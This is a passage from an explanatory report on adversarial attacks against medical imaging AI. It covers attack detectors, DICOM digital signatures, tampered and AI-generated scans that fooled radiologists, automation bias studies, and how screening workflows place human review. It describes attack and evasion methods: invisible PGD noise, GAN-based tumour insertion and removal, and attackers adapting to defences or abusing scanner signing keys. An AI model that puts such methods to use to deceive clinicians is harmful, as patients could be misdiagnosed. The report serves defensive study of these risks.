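Detectors using the raw features scored above 0.98 in every test. On everyday photographs, the leading detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Where some attacks were harder to detect than others, FGSM was the hardest, and it had done the least damage to the diagnostic networks.

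The researchers also report that a detector trained on one kind of attack recognised the others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 in every case. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they trained and tested the detectors on the same full set of images, changing only the attack, so each detector had already seen every unaltered image in its test.

Ma and colleagues explain the high scores using maps of the areas that most influenced the network's answer. In an everyday photograph of a cat, an attack moved the network's attention from the ear to the face, still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They also found that the features of an unaltered medical image are simple and usually cover a small area, so a slight distortion stands out. The maps show only a few examples, and a shift away from the lesion can't explain why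 the detectors also recognised altered images of healthy patients, who have no lesion.

Researchers still build detectors on the principle that small changes to an image can leave abnormal patterns in the deep features. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) starts from this principle but tests it on everyday photographs.

### Detectors for cancer images

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) reports less reliable detection in tests of five detectors on CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were large networks that learned to classify the whole image as altered or unaltered. The other three were simpler classifiers that used deep features. The table gives the share of images each detector classified correctly when PGD could change each pixel by up to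 0.004, or about one grey level.

| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression on features | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine on features | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest on features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

Ma and colleagues had also used a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on raw features, with almost perfect results. The difference may arise because Joel and colleagues took their features from a separate DenseNet, and an attack on the diagnostic network doesn't necessarily change the features of a different network.

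All five detectors did worse as the perturbations became smaller. Training a detector on fainter perturbations helped it find faint attacks, until the altered and unaltered images became too similar for it to learn the difference. Joel and colleagues argue that this weakness is tolerable because very faint attacks seldom change the diagnosis. That is more reassuring about an attacker who needs to alter one particular image than about a fraudster with hundreds to choose from, who could use only those on which a faint attack works.

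The same study compared detection with adversarial training on a half-and-half mixture of ordinary and attacked images. These are the resulting accuracies of the diagnostic networks:

| Images | No defence | ResNet detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

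The researchers conclude that the two defences are about equally effective and that combining them may be safer. The combination performed best only on CT, by less than two points. The comparison also favours detection, because the score excluded altered images that the detector caught. With the detector, the network regained its ordinary accuracy on the remaining CT and mammography images. A clinic would still need a diagnosis for each patient whose image the software rejected, whereas an adversarially trained network at least attempts one.

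### Adding noise and comparing the predictions

A newer method needs no second model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise to the image and measure how much the diagnostic network's prediction changes. They reason that an adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern. Noise with a typical strength of 0.03, or about eight grey levels, disrupts a perturbation of two or three levels but leaves the anatomy recognisable. The noise should therefore shift the prediction for an altered image back towards the original diagnosis but barely change the prediction for an unaltered one.

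To decide how large a swing is suspicious, the researchers measured how much noise changed the predicted probabilities for unaltered images and set the threshold at two standard deviations. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08, and an attack has lowered the probability of pneumonia on an X-ray from 0.95 to 0.40. If adding noise brings the probability back up to 0.85, the change of 0.45 triggers an alarm. The researchers added noise eight times and used the median, in case one random pattern had an unusual effect.

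The researchers tested three network designs on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using four standard attacks. On average, the method detected 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, and the figure in the paper's abstract is the highest one.

The averages leave out images the network had already misclassified and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since missing one does no harm. When the researchers included both groups for one chest X-ray network, the detection rate was 86.1%. They also chose the noise strength that gave the best results, apparently on the same images used for the test, which would make the averages somewhat too high.

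It is also unclear why the method works. In the linear model described earlier, noise would shift the score by the same small amount whether or not someone had attacked the image. But the same shift in score changes the probability much more when the probability is near 50%. Most of the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, so many of the altered images probably had probabilities near 50%. The results may not apply to altered images with probabilities further from 50%.

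### When the attacker knows about the detector

None of these experiments included an attacker who tried to evade the detector as well as fool the diagnostic network. Ma and colleagues expected that better attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones. In the Ben-Gurion University study *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (2026), Levy, Amit and Mirsky observe that earlier research on medical defences had not considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They report that an informed attacker could evade five advanced defences and still fool the diagnostic model. Their study is qualitative, so it provides evidence that evasion is possible but does not measure how often it would succeed.

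Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method. But their argument, that noise destroys information an attack would need, is only that such an attack would be difficult to create, and they don't report trying to create one. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated several defences that relied on random changes to the image. The claim remains the inventors' own opinion until independent researchers have tried to break this method too.

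### How many alarms would be false?

Attacks are presumably rare, which makes detection difficult even if nobody tries to evade the detector. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is altered, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99%. For a million images, the results would be:

| | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

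The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. A hospital that processed 500 images a day would get about five alarms a day but only one altered image every 20 days. Staff who had investigated dozens of false alarms in a row might well stop taking the alarms seriously. At the average rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report, there would be more than 300 false alarms for each true one.

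The specificity would have to be about 99.99% for true alarms to be as common as false ones. A test would need tens of thousands of unaltered images to measure that with any confidence, and the chest X-ray test set in the noise experiment had only 624. An AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 doesn't establish such a specificity either, because it doesn't determine the false alarm rate at any particular threshold.

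A much larger share of alarms would be correct where there is already a reason for suspicion. If an insurer audits 10,000 images from doctors whose claims look odd, and one in 20 is altered, the same detector would raise 495 true alarms and 95 false ones. Detectors may therefore be more useful for investigating suspected fraud than for checking every image in a hospital.

### Hashes and digital signatures

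The other approach checks the file rather than the content of the picture. A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. If someone changes one pixel by one grey level, the hash will almost certainly be completely different, so this check can detect perturbations too faint to see.

A hash stored beside the image isn't enough, because anyone who can alter the image can also calculate a new hash and replace the old one. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of linked keys. The scanner keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public one. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) sets out the signing process, and a check at the other end completes it:

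1. The scanner calculates a hash of the pixel data and some of the accompanying information.
2. It encrypts the hash with its private key. The result is the signature.
3. It adds the signature to the file, with a certificate that identifies the key's owner and contains the public key.
4. Before the diagnostic network analyses the image, the receiving software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to recover the original one. If the two differ, the signed data has changed.

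An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered image. Checking the signature also avoids most of the base-rate problem, because an untouched file always matches. It would expose an image that no scanner took, too. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America about AI-generated X-rays, recommends attaching signatures automatically at capture and linking them to the technologist. It also recommends invisible watermarks, which embed identifying data in the picture.

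Encrypting the connection between two computers gives narrower protection than a signature, which stays with the file. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, the usual protocol, TLS, is designed to prevent tampering while data is travelling. It does not protect images from alteration in the archive.

### Why a valid signature may be hard to get

The DICOM standard does not require scanners to sign their images. The 2024 edition of *Security and System Management Profiles* describes a "creator" signature as a way to check, throughout an image's lifetime, that the pixel data has not changed since it was created, but leaves its use to the manufacturer. If a clinic accepts unsigned images, an attacker can alter an image and remove its signature.

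A creator signature must cover the pixels, the equipment and the identifiers of the study, but it need not cover the patient's name. Manufacturers may sign more, but if they leave the name out, someone could put another patient's name on a genuine image without invalidating the signature.

Legitimate processing can also break a signature. One of DICOM's security profiles forbids systems from changing or removing any of the data they receive when they pass an image on. Diagnostic software usually crops and shrinks images, so it has to check the signature first. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft change to the standard, that even reorganising the compressed pixel data can make a signature invalid. A hospital whose systems did this routinely would get false alarms.

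The cryptography is also out of date. A hash is useful only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The current standard still permits MD5, although it notes that the function's inventors advise against using it. The draft would stop new signatures from using MD5 and two other old functions. It would also replace the certificate format, which most current systems no longer support, according to Zhang and colleagues.

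Someone also has to issue the certificates and arrange for every recipient to check them. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* identified the lack of this infrastructure as an obstacle in 2007. Levy and colleagues nevertheless recommend digital signatures and better general security as alternatives to the defences they defeated. This is sound advice for attacks on stored or transmitted images, because an attacker would have to steal a key or break the cryptography to evade a signature, and knowing how the diagnostic network works doesn't help with either.

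### What a signature cannot detect

A signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking. Like the stored fingerprint, it cannot expose an adversarial patch that was already on the camera's lens. The noise method is also weak against such patches, as its inventors acknowledge, because a little noise has less effect on a large, strong pattern.

A compromised scanner is a more serious problem. According to the DICOM standard, service or installation engineers typically set the private key as part of a device's configuration. An attacker who controls the device could alter images before it signs them, or perhaps copy the key and sign altered images elsewhere. If a retinal camera relies on an ordinary computer to sign its images, a flaw in the computer's operating system could undermine every signature. Malicious software could also alter an image after its signature is checked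 but before the network analyses it.

A valid signature also does not show that an image is fit for diagnosis. A blurred photograph, an overexposed one and an MRI scan from which the reconstruction software has erased a tumour would all pass, because each file is unchanged since the device produced it. A detector based on deep features might flag some of these images, since their features could be unusual too. The experiments described here did not test this, and a detector trained only to find attacks would not have learned to treat a blurred image as altered.

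## Can a clinician tell when the software has gone wrong?

A clinician can catch a wrong result only if something contradicts it. An attack such as PGD adds faint noise that doesn't visibly change what the image shows. If the software reports no cancer but the mammogram still shows a tumour, a clinician who reads the mammogram independently can see that the result doesn't fit. But if an attacker has erased the tumour from the image, the mammogram looks healthy and nothing in it contradicts the result.

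| What the attacker does | What the image shows | What the software reports | What could expose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds invisible noise to an image of cancer | Cancer | No cancer | The image itself |
| Removes a cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Traces of editing, or the patient's other records |
| Adds a cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Traces of editing, or the patient's other records |

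Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* and suggest that an expert may find noise attacks easy to catch. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) similarly argues that an altered X-ray can still support the same clinical reading when the software's output changes substantially, and recommends human oversight partly for that reason.

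Clinicians can also spot some accidental errors but not others. A radiologist can see that software has miscounted a patient's kidneys, but not that reconstruction software has left a tumour out of an MRI scan.

### Mammograms with a cancer added or removed

Zhou and colleagues trained a network to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without, using 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They also trained two image generators, one to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and the other to remove it from mammograms with cancer. Both were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to detect them, so that both improve.

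The table shows how the diagnostic network did on the test images, before and after tampering.

| Original image | Classified correctly before tampering | Of these, fooled after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, later removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer, later added | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| All | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The overall figure of 69.1% is close to the figure for added cancers because most of the original images showed no cancer. Removing cancers may have worked better partly because the network already tended to classify images as "no cancer", having missed 40% of the real cancers.

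The researchers then asked five breast radiologists to label each of 436 images, half of them fake, as real, not real or unsure. In a teaching session, the radiologists then studied 100 real images beside their fake versions, with a third image showing the difference. Nobody explained what to look for. Afterwards the radiologists labelled 440 new images, again half fake.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified, before → after teaching | Real images recognised, before → after teaching |
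|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Before the teaching session, the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the most experienced reader identified the fewest. Afterward, only readers 2 and 3 were clearly better at finding fakes, and reader 2 also rejected many more real images, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that teaching helped all four of the more experienced readers. The five readers labeled an average of 64% of the images correctly both before and after the session, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

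Readers who suspect fakes also distrust genuine images. In an earlier session, the same readers saw 100 genuine mammograms without being told whether any were fake, and recognised 53% to 92% of them as real. Even reader 4, the best at finding fakes, rejected 6% of the real images in the mixed set. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, a reader with that record would reject more than 800 genuine images for every fake they found. Automatic detectors have the same problem when attacks are rare.

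The readers made no diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show how often a fake would have led to the wrong treatment. Nor does it show how often a radiologist looking for cancer would have suspected a fake, though probably less often than these readers, who were looking for fakes. The readers also had only the mammogram, whereas a clinic might have the patient's earlier images.

It's also hard to know how well the results apply to full-sized images. The fakes measured 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, much smaller than the originals. Two of the readers also looked at versions of 1,024 by 832 pixels. Before teaching, reader 1 found 61% of the fakes at that size, about twice the share found in the larger images, but reader 2 found 31%, compared with 51% in the larger images.

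### CT scans with a cancer added or removed

Radiologists did make diagnoses in the *CT-GAN* experiment (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). The researchers' program tampers with a lung scan by cutting out a small cube of tissue and blanking its centre. A GAN trained on cancerous nodules or on healthy tissue then fills the gap to match the surroundings. The program adds grain like that of the original scan, so the new tissue doesn't look too smooth, and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic, so malicious software could carry it out inside a hospital's network. The researchers also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network in a covert security test.

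Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without being told about any tampering. The program had added cancers to 30 scans, removed cancers from 30 and left 20 untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where the program had added it, and judged 94% of patients healthy when it had removed their cancers. (One of the paper's tables gives a lower figure for removals, 81 of 90 readings, or 90%.) They read carefully, spending about ten minutes on each scan and getting 59 of 60 readings of untouched scans right.

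The radiologists agreed that about a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near one of the removed cancers, and the others mentioned nothing.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones. These percentages are rough estimates because three radiologists each read only five scans of each kind, so they represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings. The paper also gives averages of 70% and 90%, which appear to count the diagnostic software as a fourth reader.

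The warning probably helped more with added cancers because a suspicious radiologist can examine an added nodule closely, while a removed one leaves nothing obvious to examine. The warned radiologists also flagged genuine nodules and untouched tissue as tampered with, and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a radiologist in that position might decide not to report anything.

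Cruder tampering was much easier to see. When the researchers pasted in nodules taken from other scans, one of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong grain.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested software that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. They report that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with, although their table lists four of the 30 removed cancers as detected. A clinician who used this software as a second opinion would usually have found that its diagnosis matched their own. With tampered images, such a match is therefore no evidence that either diagnosis is right.

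The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have noticed so little because of inattentional blindness, the failure to see something obvious while concentrating on another task. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a demonstration in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

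### X-rays that no scanner took

An attacker could also replace the whole image. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. One set had 154 images of various parts of the body, with fakes made by ChatGPT, and the other had 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by a specialised model called RoentGen, according to the team's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

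The researchers first asked the radiologists to diagnose the images in the ChatGPT set and rate their quality, without revealing the purpose of the study. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed without prompting that some images were AI-generated. The press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, is worded so loosely that 41% could be mistaken for the share of fake images detected, rather than the share of radiologists who noticed that there were any.

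Once the researchers had told them about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the ChatGPT set, which contained 154 of the 264 images, and 70% of the chest X-rays. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on the first set and from 62% to 78% on the second. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs.

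The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. With the fakes, this means they usually saw the disease the image was made to show, which is what a fraudster would want.

A fully generated image may be easier to detect in a clinic than a scan with one altered nodule. Zhou and colleagues expect that radiologists would notice when an image does not fit the patient's earlier images, diagnoses or medical history. This works only if the patient has such records and someone compares the image with them. It would offer little protection on a first visit or for a new injury, and injury claims are among the more likely uses of a fake X-ray.

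### When the disease is still visible

Attacks with invisible noise ought to be easier to catch, because the evidence for the correct reading remains visible in the image. But the clinician has to trust that evidence over the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own evidence against it. Researchers measure it by deliberately showing wrong outputs to people reading the images.

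In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram had a rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

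| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the system's suggestion was correct, so the difference in their skill showed only when it was wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

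The drop of up to 60 percentage points may exaggerate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not testing the radiologists without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores above their usual level, so part of the drop could be the loss of that help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they use a real product.

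Wrong advice may also mislead people whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse under either label. The paper also notes that older computer-aided detection software caused readers to miss cancers they found when working alone.

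### What happens when real software misses a cancer

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with the product's prompts, which mark suspicious areas and score them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

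The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the software had missed fell from 71% when they read unaided to 39% when they used the software. Unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, this study compares readers with their own unaided performance, so help from correct prompts cannot explain the fall. It also shows that long experience is not enough to protect readers from the software's errors.

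The researchers tracked the readers' eyes to find out why. With AI, the readers fixed their gaze on points in these images about 6% less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Sensitivity fell by nearly half, so less searching probably explains only part of the effect. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

Readers did better with AI, however, when the software raised false alarms. They correctly dismissed 39% of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without AI. The researchers suggest that readers may ignore false prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A low score may even reassure them. In one normal case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did after seeing prompts with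 scores of 35 or less.

Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would lower their sensitivity and raise their specificity. Because every reader worked without AI first, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of seeing the cases again. Nearly half of the cases also involved a software error, a far higher share than a screening reader would meet in practice.

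Evidence from routine screening also suggests that radiologists are willing to overrule a false alarm. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which involved about 55,000 women in Stockholm, software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports these recall rates, meaning the share of women whom the clinic called back for more tests:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled |
|---|---|
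| Software only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |

The clinic was about three times as likely to act on a suspicion raised by one radiologist alone as on one raised by the software alone, although the software identified cancer at a higher rate. Too little trust in the software can therefore also lead to deaths. These results suggest that an attacker would find it easier to hide a disease than to fabricate one, at least where experienced radiologists read the images. Inexperienced readers may be more easily deceived by a fabricated disease, because in the study by Dratsch and colleagues they were the most likely to accept a rating that was too high.

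### Does it help to judge first?

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, that found little sign that radiologists defend opinions they have already formed. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the ratings by one category.

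In some cases radiologists saw the AI rating before making a decision, and in others they saw it afterwards and could revise their decision. The table shows how often wrong ratings without heatmaps misled them.

| Readers | Rating shown first | Reader judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |

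The overall difference is only four cases, and the two columns measure slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the wrong rating first might have made the same mistake without it, while one who judged first was counted only if they abandoned a correct answer. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think judging first is enough protection. With only six readers and changes of a single category, it also can't rule out a larger benefit in other conditions.

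Heatmaps appeared to help more, lowering the rates to 17.8% and 17.2%, but the radiologists were then seeing each case for the third time. The researchers had also changed the ratings by hand, so if the heatmaps still came from the software's original answers, they may have contradicted the false ratings. In a real attack, the same network would produce both the false rating and the heatmap. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

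*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, found a smaller effect when people judged first. Its table of changed decisions gives the difference between each person's accuracy before and after seeing the software's answer and heatmap:

| | When the AI was correct | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
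| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

If these effects stayed the same, the feedback would improve overall accuracy as long as the software was right in more than about a quarter of cases, or about two-fifths for students. Most devices are right far more often than that. The calculation is less reassuring when the software is under attack, because the attacker chooses which cases it gets wrong.

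Seeing a different answer can also give people good reason to re-examine the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first readings. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI. Software that makes the same mistake as a resident could therefore increase the resident's confidence in the wrong answer.

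### How often does this harm patients?

These experiments measure how clinicians respond when the software is wrong, and they include far more software errors than normal. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a figure closer to ordinary use, from a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output in 32 AI-assisted observations (0.6%), and they clearly adopted an error from the software in only 12 (0.2%). On average, the AI made them considerably more accurate.

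This result is consistent with the others because 0.2% is a share of all AI-assisted observations, including those in which the AI was right. If software were wrong in 1% of cases and pathologists accepted a fifth of its errors, the share would also be 0.2%. Automation bias does little damage while errors are rare, but an attack or a faulty camera could make errors common without changing how readily people accept them.

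### Has anyone tested clinicians on invisible noise?

There appears to be no published study in which clinicians saw both a medical image with invisible adversarial noise and the wrong output the noise caused. It is therefore plausible but untested that a radiologist would easily catch such an error.

*Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) comes closest to testing this. The researchers chose 20 pathology images that contained tumour cells and that a network had classified correctly until an attack reversed its answer. They then asked one pathologist, who did not know the correct labels, to label the original and altered versions. This tests whether the attack's noise changes what an expert sees, but not whether the expert would resist the network's wrong answer, because labelling the images did not involve seeing that answer. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical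 diagnosis*, ten radiologists read 720 mammography exams that the researchers had blurred, but blurring is not an attack and removes some visible detail.

The automation bias studies used other kinds of error. Dratsch's and Pesapane's teams invented the wrong ratings. Taib and colleagues used ordinary software mistakes, as did Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. In that study, nine radiologists read brain scans on which commercial software had reported aneurysms that were not there.

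Errors caused by adversarial noise could be easier to notice than the software's ordinary mistakes. Many ordinary mistakes probably occur on difficult images, which radiologists are also unsure about. Adversarial noise can reverse the result even for a large, obvious tumour, and a radiologist would then have a strong reason to reject a report of "no cancer".

Errors caused by an attack could also be harder to notice. The networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked were almost completely confident in their wrong answers, and a confident answer may be more persuasive. An attacker could restrict the attack to borderline cases, as the dermatologist does in their insurance fraud scenario. Suppose adversarial noise made the software miss 100 cancers as difficult as those in the study by Taib and colleagues. Readers who behaved like those in the study would find about 39 of them, compared with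 71 if they had not seen the software's output.

The gap extends beyond medicine. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues observe that researchers have paid little attention to how attacks affect the people who use a model. They study attacks designed to make people trust a model less. In a hospital, an attacker could do this by causing errors that clinicians are certain to notice. Catching each error would protect that patient, but clinicians might then ignore the software when it was right.

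## How should human review be arranged so that it catches malfunctions?

A clinician can correct a wrong output only if they look at the image. Hospitals and screening programmes decide in advance which images a person reads, how many people read each one, and whether the readers can see the software's output. These decisions matter most when software wrongly labels an image that shows disease as normal, because a year or more may pass before anyone looks at that image again.

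### Five arrangements

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and sorted them by the software's role. Most of the arrangements in the table come from their review, which also distinguishes readers who judge an image before seeing the software's output from those who see it from the start.

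| Arrangement | If the software raises a false alarm | If the software misses disease |
|---|---|---|
| People read first, then see the output | A person reviews it | People have already read the image without the wrong output |
| People read with the output in view | A person reviews it | People read the image with the wrong output beside it |
| Software replaces one of two readers | The other reader sees the image, and an arbitrator usually settles disagreements | One person reads the image instead of two |
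| Software decides how many people read | Two people usually read the image | One person reads the image instead of two |
| Software clears low-risk images | A person reviews it | Nobody reads the image |

In some versions of the last arrangement, the software also recalls the highest-scoring patients without a radiologist's review, so no person checks a false alarm until the follow-up tests. Where software replaces a reader, an arbitrator who settles disagreements can wrongly dismiss a cancer that the human reader found. A programme could prevent this by recalling every patient whom either the reader or the software flags, but in one German simulation that rule raised the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%.

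### A thousand altered mammograms

Suppose an attacker adds invisible noise to 1,000 mammograms that show cancer, and the software scores all of them as normal. The cancers are still visible, and a radiologist reading alone finds 80% of them. If two radiologists miss cancers independently of each other, together they find 96%. (Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the true figure would be lower.)

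| Arrangement | Altered images that a person reads | Cancers that at least one person flags |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read before seeing the output | 1,000 | 960 |
| One person reads before seeing the output | 1,000 | 800 |
| One person reads with the output in view | 1,000 | 800 or fewer |
| Software replaces one of two readers | 1,000 | 800, all of which go to arbitration |
| Software assigns one reader to low-risk images | 1,000 | 800 or fewer |
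| Software clears low-risk images | 0 | 0 |
| Software clears low-risk images, with a 5% random audit | 50 | 40 |

"Or fewer" allows for automation bias. If the wrong output lowered sensitivity in the same proportion as in the study by Taib and colleagues (from 71% to 39%), a reader who could see the output would find about 440 of the 1,000 cancers. That is a serious loss, but the reader would still find 11 times as many cancers as the audit, so whether someone reads the image at all matters most.

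### Keeping a false "normal" away from the reader

The GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen used software only to add cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women whose mammograms went through ordinary double reading while the software ran in the background. Staff saw the software's result only if it suggested recalling a woman whom the readers had not recalled.

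This happened in 1,345 cases, about one in eight. A further review led to 55 recalls and uncovered 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary reading had found. If the software had wrongly called any of those 106 cancers normal, no reader would have known, so the mistake could not have changed a decision.

The experiment by Pesapane's team, in which judging the image first made little difference, is consistent with this because its readers could still abandon a correct answer. In GEMINI, the software could prompt a recall but not cancel one. That restriction probably protects patients more than the order of reading does.

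However, this arrangement saves no work. It increased readings by about 6% and recalls by 11.3%, although 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Many programmes want software because they are short of radiologists, so they are unlikely to settle for an arrangement that doesn't reduce the workload. De Vries and colleagues also simulated 16 other arrangements. In the one they preferred, the software replaced the second reader when it and the first reader both classified a mammogram as normal, which would have cut readings by up to 31%.

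The German study PRAIM combined reading before seeing the software's output with reading alongside it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal", and readers who used it saw the tag in their worklist. If a reader dismissed an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

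The software showed readers a "normal" tag before they judged an examination, but showed any suspicion only afterward. An attack that hides cancer would produce this tag. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on unclassified ones, though the tagged ones may have been easier to read.

Readers in PRAIM may have missed some cancers because the software had tagged the examinations as normal. The software also scored the women in the control group, but their readers did not see its output. Those readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software considered normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Readers in the AI group found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. After adjustment for such differences, the AI group had the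 higher overall detection rate, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7.

### Replacing the second reader

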